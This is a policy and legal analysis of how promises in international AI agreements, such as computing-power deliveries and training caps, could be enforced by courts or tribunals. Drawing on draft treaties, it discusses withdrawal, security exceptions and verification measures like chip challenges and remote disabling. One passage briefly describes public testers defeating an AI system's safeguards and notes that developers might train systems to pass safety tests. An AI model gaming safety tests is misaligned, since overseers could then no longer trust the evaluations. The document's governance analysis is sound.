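A dispute between Australia and the United States would also have no obvious court. Australia accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, but the United States no longer does. Both are parties to the 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which obliges them to criminalise intentional unauthorised access and to help each other's investigations. Disputes under the convention can go to arbitration or to the ICJ only if both sides agree. Their free trade agreement provides for panels, but these hear only disputes about that agreement.

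Even if the United States consented, Australia would have to show that the US government knew of the legal claim against it, a test the Marshall Islands failed. Albanese said that Australia had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but a complaint to a company does not show that its government knows of a claim. Australia could address this by sending a diplomatic note to Washington.

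National courts could hear a case against OpenAI, but laws on computer access usually require intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count. A judgment against the company would not settle what the United States owes Australia, and the United States would generally be immune if Australia sued it in an Australian court.

### Asking for an advisory opinion on AI

An advisory opinion would not require the consent of the states concerned, and no state could veto a General Assembly request for one under Article 96 of the UN Charter. Vanuatu gathered the support of more than 130 countries for the request for an opinion on climate change, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2023.

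A specialised UN agency such as UNESCO or the International Telecommunication Union could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion, but only on matters within its own field. In 1996 the Court answered the General Assembly's question about nuclear weapons but refused to answer a similar one from the World Health Organization, because the legality of using such weapons fell outside the organisation's field.

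The Court's answer would depend heavily on how the Assembly worded its question. In the climate opinion the Court repeated that it cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". If the Assembly asked whether frontier AI states must share their models or their profits, the Court would probably find at most a general duty to cooperate. If it asked whether a state may lawfully build AI far more capable than today's, the Court might find no specific rule and leave the main issue open, as it did with the use of nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence.

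The Court could more easily answer a question about what existing law requires states to do to prevent AI systems developed or operated by companies under their jurisdiction from causing significant harm in other states. A second part could ask about the legal consequences of failing to do so, as the climate request did. The Court could then say whether due diligence includes making companies report serious incidents, and whether a government must warn the affected state. The request should probably leave out the Australian portal, because the United States could object that the Assembly was putting a bilateral dispute before the Court without US consent.

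No government appears to have proposed such a request, though individual lawyers may have done so. A state considering one would have to weigh the risk that the Court would say the duty covers only physical harm, or that the evidence about AI is too unsettled to support a demanding standard. Frontier AI states could cite either answer for years. The judges who wrote the climate opinion could draw on three decades of treaties and scientific assessments. The sponsors of an AI request might do better to wait until the UN's scientific panel has published enough for the Court to rely on.

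## How an AI promise could be drafted for a tribunal

In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to begin talks on a common framework for managing the risks of AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wanted states to establish the framework by the following year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Researchers have already published draft treaties that such talks could use, but the drafts offer little to a state without frontier AI that wants a ruling against a state with it.

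### Complaints under the published drafts

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, propose a ban on training AI systems with more than a set amount of computation. The ban would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues modelled the main prohibition on Article I of the NPT (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026).

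Under Article XI of the draft, any party may raise a concern about another. The accused state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complainant may ask the Executive Council to adjudicate. The council can order extra monitoring, make a violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware.

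The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act by consensus. The draft makes no exception for a member accused of a violation. A state without frontier AI could therefore complain about the United States, but the council could find a violation only if the United States agreed. If the United States and China both accused that state, it would have no vote.

Article XI names no court. According to the commentary beneath it, parties are encouraged to refer cases to the ICJ, but this seems to describe the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the article draws on and which allows referral only by mutual consent.

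The council could also amend the agreement by consensus, without the other parties' approval. In that respect the draft is more unequal than the NPT, whose five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment but cannot impose one.

A companion version, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives other states more influence. Under its *Article III*, a conference of all the parties elects the council and considers compliance matters the council reports to it. A majority might then criticise a frontier AI state, if the council passed the matter on. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website, admits that its writers are "not well-versed in international law" and offers the text as an illustration.

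Miotti (2023) drafted a shorter treaty with a similar ban in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Article XII requires states in a dispute to consult each other and settle it by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, so a claimant could go to court only with the other side's consent, as under the NPT. The treaty's promises are also loose. Article IX obliges the parties to pursue good-faith negotiations on "effective measures" to end an AI arms race, which is almost the wording of Article VI of the NPT. Governments that signed it would face the same disagreement over what those words require, which has gone on for five decades under the NPT.

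Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models a "Secure Chips Agreement" on the NPT. An international agency would help check whether each country regulates frontier AI adequately, and the participating states would refuse to export the most advanced chips to countries that did not. If an excluded country later complied, the participating states could reassess. Belfield accepts that critics could see the same unfair divide in the agreement as in the NPT, and thinks chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. His account of how the agreement would operate mentions no court or appeal. The exporters could enforce it by stopping shipments, but an importer that thought it had met the conditions could only ask for a reassessment.

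*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that an international network of government AI safety institutes be able to pause development it judges too risky. Japan, Singapore, France and Canada have such institutes, so states outside the United States and China might have real influence, depending on how the network voted. But the power to pause development would not help a state collect a benefit it had been promised.

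### The same shortfall under three clauses

How much a tribunal could help such a state depends on how the parties word the promise. Suppose that a frontier AI state (the provider) persuades a smaller state (the recipient) to accept limits on its own AI chips, and offers it computing power in return. The figures in this example are invented. During the talks, officials on both sides mention 12 million chip-hours a year, enough to keep about 1,370 chips running all year. A chip-hour is one hour on a chip as fast as Nvidia's H100. In 2030 the provider delivers 7.5 million chip-hours.

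The treaty might require the parties to "share the benefits of AI equitably", or the provider to "negotiate access to computing power in good faith". It might also set a quantity, requiring the provider to deliver 12 million chip-hours by 31 December each year. An independent auditor would have to certify the total by 31 January, and a reserve held by a third party would have to supply any missing hours, plus 20%, within 30 days.

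| | Share benefits equitably | Negotiate access in good faith | Deliver 12 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 7.5 million is less than a fair share | The provider stalled or would not compromise | The provider delivered 4.5 million too few |
| Evidence | Each side's needs and means, and any other help given | Letters, offers and delays | The auditor's certificate |
| Likely defence | Free software and training courses are benefits too | It replied promptly and made a serious offer | The count is wrong, or an emergency prevented delivery |
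| Likely remedy | A declaration that the parties should consult | An order to resume talks | 5.4 million chip-hours from the reserve |

Courts can apply the word "equitable". When they divide the seabed between neighbouring states, for example, they compare the lengths of the two coasts and correct a boundary that would be badly out of proportion. No measure is as obvious for AI. A judge could compare populations, poverty or the value of what the recipient gave up, but nothing in the clause favours one over another. The recipient would probably lose, or win a declaration too general to use.

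To decide whether the provider had kept the promise to negotiate, the judge would read the correspondence. If the provider had ignored letters for a year, the recipient could win. If the provider had offered 7.5 million chip-hours, explained that demand at home had risen and invited a counter-offer, it would probably have met its obligation. Even if the recipient won, it would get only more talks, which the provider could attend in good faith without delivering any more chip-hours.

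If the promise sets a fixed quantity, the recipient needs little more than the certificate. If the reserve failed, arbitrators could award money instead. At an invented price of $3 per chip-hour, replacing the missing 4.5 million chip-hours would cost $13.5 million. The money would help only if someone were allowed to sell the recipient the capacity, which an agreement like Belfield's might prevent.

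Besides the number of hours, the clause would need to define when the capacity must be available and how well it must perform. Otherwise, a provider could offer the hours at night, on chips too poorly connected to run a large model, and claim to have delivered.

The promise would also have to limit how the recipient used the chip-hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s could train a model at their monitored threshold in about a week. At that rate, 12 million chip-hours could train about 45 models at the higher threshold, above which they want to ban training. Limiting use would give the provider a further defence whenever it suspected misuse, and the auditor would have to check use as well as delivery.

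A fixed quantity also loses value. Belfield points out that each generation of advanced chips is out of date within years or even months, so 12 million H100-hours might be generous in 2030 and trivial by 2036. The provider could instead promise a percentage of its total computing capacity. Scher and colleagues' draft would supply the total, because it requires each party to register its large chip clusters and update the register at least every 90 days. But the recipient would need to trust the provider's figure for all its data centres, including military ones. A quantity that rises each year at an agreed rate would be easier to audit.

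### When the restrictions should end

States that accept limits on AI will want to know how long the limits will last. If they cap their AI training on the understanding that the cap is temporary, they could end up like the non-nuclear states, which extended the NPT indefinitely without obtaining a date for disarmament.

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, reviewed treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) and found none that listed specific achievements after which the whole treaty would end. Most simply let a party leave. He then graded possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement by several standards, including accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real danger) and verifiability (whether everyone can tell that the parties have met it).

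Finke finds that accuracy and verifiability usually conflict. He rates a fixed expiry date high on verifiability but low on accuracy, since AI may be no safer when the date arrives. He rates progress in safety research and in society's readiness high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. He would rank accuracy first, national sovereignty second and verifiability third. That ranking would be awkward for a tribunal, which can apply a condition only if it can tell whether the parties have met it.

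To see how much the wording matters, suppose that a cap on AI training takes effect in 2028. In 2033, a developer in a small state presents a system it believes is safe, and its government asks for a higher cap. The frontier AI states refuse.

Under Miotti's treaty, a future agency "may" lift the cap if it acquires "compelling evidence" that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The claimant would have to show that the evidence was compelling, which experts would dispute. Even if the claimant succeeded, the agency's refusal would probably not be a breach, because "may" gives it a choice. The agency also might not exist, since the treaty only obliges the parties to negotiate its creation.

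The treaty could instead provide that the cap rises when a council of experts approves. The claimant would produce the council's vote, and the judges could enforce it without assessing the science themselves. The frontier AI states would reply that the council had answered the wrong question, for example by considering rogue AI but not mass unemployment. Finke expects such disagreements and thinks governments would see the council as a limit on their sovereignty. The frontier AI states' reply would be much weaker if the treaty listed the questions the council had to answer.

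A practical test would leave less to opinion. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. They often succeeded in some cases, but none succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found methods within five days that worked in all ten. The system would therefore have met a condition that no tester in a closed trial should succeed in every case, but it would have failed the same condition in a public trial, or a condition that allowed no harmful output at all.

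Suppose the treaty raised the cap tenfold 60 days after a system of a stated capability survived a year of public testing. The claimant would submit the test record as evidence. The respondent would argue that the test no longer measured the danger, either because developers had trained their systems to pass it or because new dangers had appeared. Finke warns that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy a condition whatever its purpose. A judge applying the text would still have to rule for the claimant unless the treaty let the parties suspend the test for stated reasons.

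The parties would also have to decide who must prove what. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", whereas another researcher would look for tests that persuade policymakers that a system is dangerous. They also quote the British government's AI safety institute, which said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The cap could therefore stay for a very long time if the developer carries the burden of proof, but uncertainty would favour lifting it if the burden falls on the states that want to keep it.

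Counting accidents would be simpler. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, and a treaty could relax its limits once the annual number fell below a set figure. But the database attributed 211 of those incidents to malicious actors, and somebody who wanted the restrictions to continue could deliberately cause more. Accidents with today's AI are also weak evidence of how more powerful systems would behave.

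The remedy for an unlawful refusal would be easier to carry out than an order to deliver computing time. A tribunal could declare that the cap had already risen, and the claimant's developers could then train larger models without anyone handing anything over. This also makes a mistake more dangerous. A provider can recover 5.4 million wrongly awarded chip-hours the following year, but if the tribunal wrongly lifts a limit on superintelligence, and the drafts are right about the risk, nobody may be able to reverse the result. That is a strong reason to let the tribunal decide only whether a specified body made a specified finding by the correct procedure, and not whether AI is safe.

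Under Finke's own recommendation, a state that wanted the restrictions lifted would probably not need a court, because they would lapse unless the parties agreed otherwise. The agreement would end after five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. By contrast, Scher and colleagues' draft has no expiry date, and the United States and China must both agree to any lasting change in the thresholds.

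### Secret evidence and security exceptions

A claimant without frontier AI would know much less than its opponent. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body passes all its information to the United States and China for their own verification. A state that raised a concern would receive only the "appropriate information" the Executive Council chose to provide. A claimant against either country would therefore depend on that country for evidence.

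An auditor's certificate would reduce that dependence. Belfield describes a system that sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared task, and the auditor learns nothing about what the task is. A similar check could help show whether the chips reserved for a recipient were available. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors could check constraints on the development and deployment of frontier AI.

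How much secret evidence the tribunal would need depends on what was promised. A promise to deliver a fixed quantity of computing from a named data centre reveals almost nothing about the provider's other work, whereas a promise of a share of national capacity puts the size of military computing in dispute. A safety condition may be worse, because the record of a failed test could explain how to make an AI system help with a weapon. The tribunal would need experts with security clearance to examine that record and report only whether the system had passed.

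A provider might also invoke a national security exception to justify delivering less. After Nicaragua's case, a frontier AI state would probably insist that the exception cover measures "it considers necessary", so that judges could not decide for themselves whether a measure was necessary.

Even that wording would leave a tribunal something to decide. In Djibouti v. France (2008), the ICJ applied a treaty that let a state refuse legal assistance if it considered that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. The Court held that France still had to use this discretion in good faith, and found that France had broken the treaty by not giving Djibouti its reasons for refusing.

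The parties could also require the provider to compensate the recipient when it invokes the security exception. If the provider diverted 4.5 million chip-hours to its armed forces, the treaty could excuse the late delivery but require payment or extra hours later. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allow this, since they provide that a valid excuse does not settle whether a state must compensate for material loss. The provider could then protect its security without leaving the recipient to bear the loss.

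### Leaving before the ruling

A state that expects to lose a case may prefer to withdraw. Scher and colleagues' draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, Miotti's six and Finke's four.

Finke bases his figure on how quickly a state outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to catch up with the leaders. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so he thinks parties should be able to leave in that time. His reasoning fits a state that fears losing its lead, but a state that relies on a promise of computing power would want much longer to find an alternative.

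Withdrawal does not cancel obligations that have already fallen due. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, ending a treaty does not affect rights the parties acquired by carrying it out before it ended, unless they agree otherwise. A court also usually keeps a case filed before withdrawal takes effect. Nicaragua sued Colombia on 26 November 2013, one day before Colombia's withdrawal from a regional treaty on settling disputes took effect, and the ICJ held in 2016 that it had jurisdiction.

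If the provider could withdraw on four months' notice, it could try to avoid a year's delivery under the invented quantity clause. If it gave notice on 1 August 2030, it would leave on 1 December, before the year's delivery was due, and could argue that it owed nothing for 2030. The parties could prevent this by making one million chip-hours due each month. They would also need to let the tribunal keep jurisdiction over earlier months after withdrawal, because the auditor would not report until January.

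Scher and colleagues discourage withdrawal differently. A state that left their agreement would have to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them, and the other parties could still attack any work on superintelligence. Those parties could plausibly impose these terms on a small country, but it is hard to see who would impose them on the United States or China.

### Whether a tribunal could keep up

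The Marshall Islands' case against the United Kingdom was dismissed for lack of jurisdiction after more than 29 months. AI could change a great deal in that time. In 2026 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling about every four months. If that continued, the length would grow more than a hundredfold in 29 months. This is an extrapolation, and METR, the research organisation that devised the measure, considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Still, a ruling in mid-2032 on access to the best AI of 2030 might be of little use.

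The ICJ can act much faster in an emergency. In March 1999 it ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German national, one day after Germany filed its case. Arizona executed him anyway, and in 2001 the Court held that such orders are binding. In 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine 18 days after Ukraine applied, and Russia ignored the order. The Court needs only a preliminary basis for jurisdiction to issue such an order, but the order lapses if the Court later finds that it lacks jurisdiction, as it did in Georgia's case against Russia in 2011.

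An emergency order would be poorly suited to a shortfall of computing time. The Court makes one only if waiting for judgment could cause irreparable harm, and it might well decide that money could make up for missing chip-hours. An order would be better suited to a threatened attack on a data centre. Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours and days, hoping that states would wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. But under their draft, the only body that could restrain the United States is a council on which it has a veto. If the agreement gave the ICJ jurisdiction, a threatened state could ask for an order within days, though the LaGrand and Ukraine cases show that the order might achieve little.

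A standing panel of arbitrators could deal with ordinary breaches more quickly. If the parties appointed it when the treaty entered into force, neither side could later delay a case by refusing to choose arbitrators. The panel would need an odd number of members and a neutral authority to fill vacancies, with no veto for the frontier AI states over the neutral seats.

Creating a permanent court for many states would take too long. A working group of the UN's trade law commission considered a standing mechanism for investment disputes in January 2020 and received UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a permanent tribunal for international investment disputes* (2025) more than five years later. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026) shows that the group was still discussing articles, such as the one on financing, in March 2026. States have less to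 decide when they set up a small panel for a single treaty, because the panel applies one text and a known group of states pays for it.

The fastest remedy would not need a ruling. In January 1981 the United States and Iran, which had broken off relations, used Algeria as a neutral intermediary to end the hostage crisis. The United States transferred about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England. Once Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the money could be released as the two governments had agreed.

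They also set up a tribunal in The Hague, with three American, three Iranian and three neutral members, and put $1 billion of Iran's money into an account to pay awards to American claimants. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The tribunal has awarded American claimants more than $2 billion, which they could collect without pursuing Iranian property around the world. In the 1990s Iran let the account stay below the minimum, so awards were guaranteed only up to the balance.

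Computing time is harder to hold in reserve than money, because an unused hour cannot be saved for later. The provider could instead prepay a cloud company in a third country, or place chips there under a neutral operator. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest, though for a different purpose, moving key AI infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate it if a party withdrew. Belfield describes chips that stop working properly unless another party keeps sending them a coded approval. He wants exporters to be able to disable smuggled chips, but the neutral operator could hold the codes for the reserve so that the provider could not switch it off during a dispute.

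The provider would need a way to correct mistakes, which could be modeled on British construction law. Since 1998, an adjudicator has normally had 28 days to decide a payment dispute. The loser must pay at once but can still take the dispute to court or arbitration. In the invented case, the auditor would report the shortfall by 31 January, and the recipient would have its 5.4 million chip-hours by early March. If the arbitrators later found that the auditor had miscounted, the provider could deduct the excess from the next year's delivery.

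AI systems might eventually carry out some of these steps. *Treaty-Following AI* examines the idea of AI agents that treat the text of a treaty as instructions. It also discusses how such agents should interpret treaties and when a state is responsible for what they do, the questions a disappointed party would take to the arbitrators. Software could release the reserve when it received the auditor's figure, but the parties could still dispute whether the figure was right.

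The parties should limit automatic release to delivery promises, because they might never be able to undo the mistaken lifting of a safety cap.

### What strong states would accept

The best argument for leaving these promises political is that frontier AI states might otherwise not make them, just as industrial countries stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention over its technology clause. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join an AI agreement only if it suits their security and economic interests, and gave the United States and China control of the council to reflect their power. They concede that the political will does not yet exist even for this version. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would be reluctant to risk either country's participation by insisting on a clause about courts.

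Strong states could also join but promise less. Suppose the provider would sign a political promise of 40 million chip-hours a year but an enforceable one of only 12 million. If it delivered a quarter of the political promise, the recipient would get 10 million and would be better off with the tribunal. If it delivered half, the recipient would get 20 million, so it would lose 8 million chip-hours a year by insisting on a tribunal. A government that planned to run its hospitals on the promised capacity might still prefer the smaller amount because it could rely on receiving it.

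Changing technology is another reason for caution, because a judge has to apply the text the parties wrote even when new chips or training methods have made it foolish. Political promises are easier to adjust, although the stronger party usually decides how.

States without frontier AI can also apply pressure without going to court. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members should jointly make access to their markets conditional on safety testing and independent audits. At the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles before entering a market. A group of large economies could use the same pressure in response to a broken promise of computing power, but a small island state would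 need the group to act on its behalf.

Some of these countries could also insist on a tribunal. The non-nuclear states had little left to offer once they had given up the bomb, but frontier AI still depends on a few suppliers elsewhere. Scher and colleagues note that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Their chip controls, like Belfield's, would hardly work without the Netherlands and Taiwan. The Netherlands could make its cooperation conditional on a right to binding arbitration, and ask for every party to have that right. Taiwan would probably have to negotiate through a separate arrangement, since most governments do not recognise it as a state.

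Negotiators could also put the tribunal in an optional protocol, so that a state could accept the limits on AI without accepting the court. The United States joined a protocol of this kind to the 1963 convention on consular relations and relied on it when it sued Iran over the hostages in 1979. It withdrew from the protocol in 2005, after losing a case about Mexican prisoners, but remained bound by the convention. A recipient that feared a similar withdrawal could ask for several years of computing time in advance, held in reserve in a third country so that it would still be there if the provider left the protocol.
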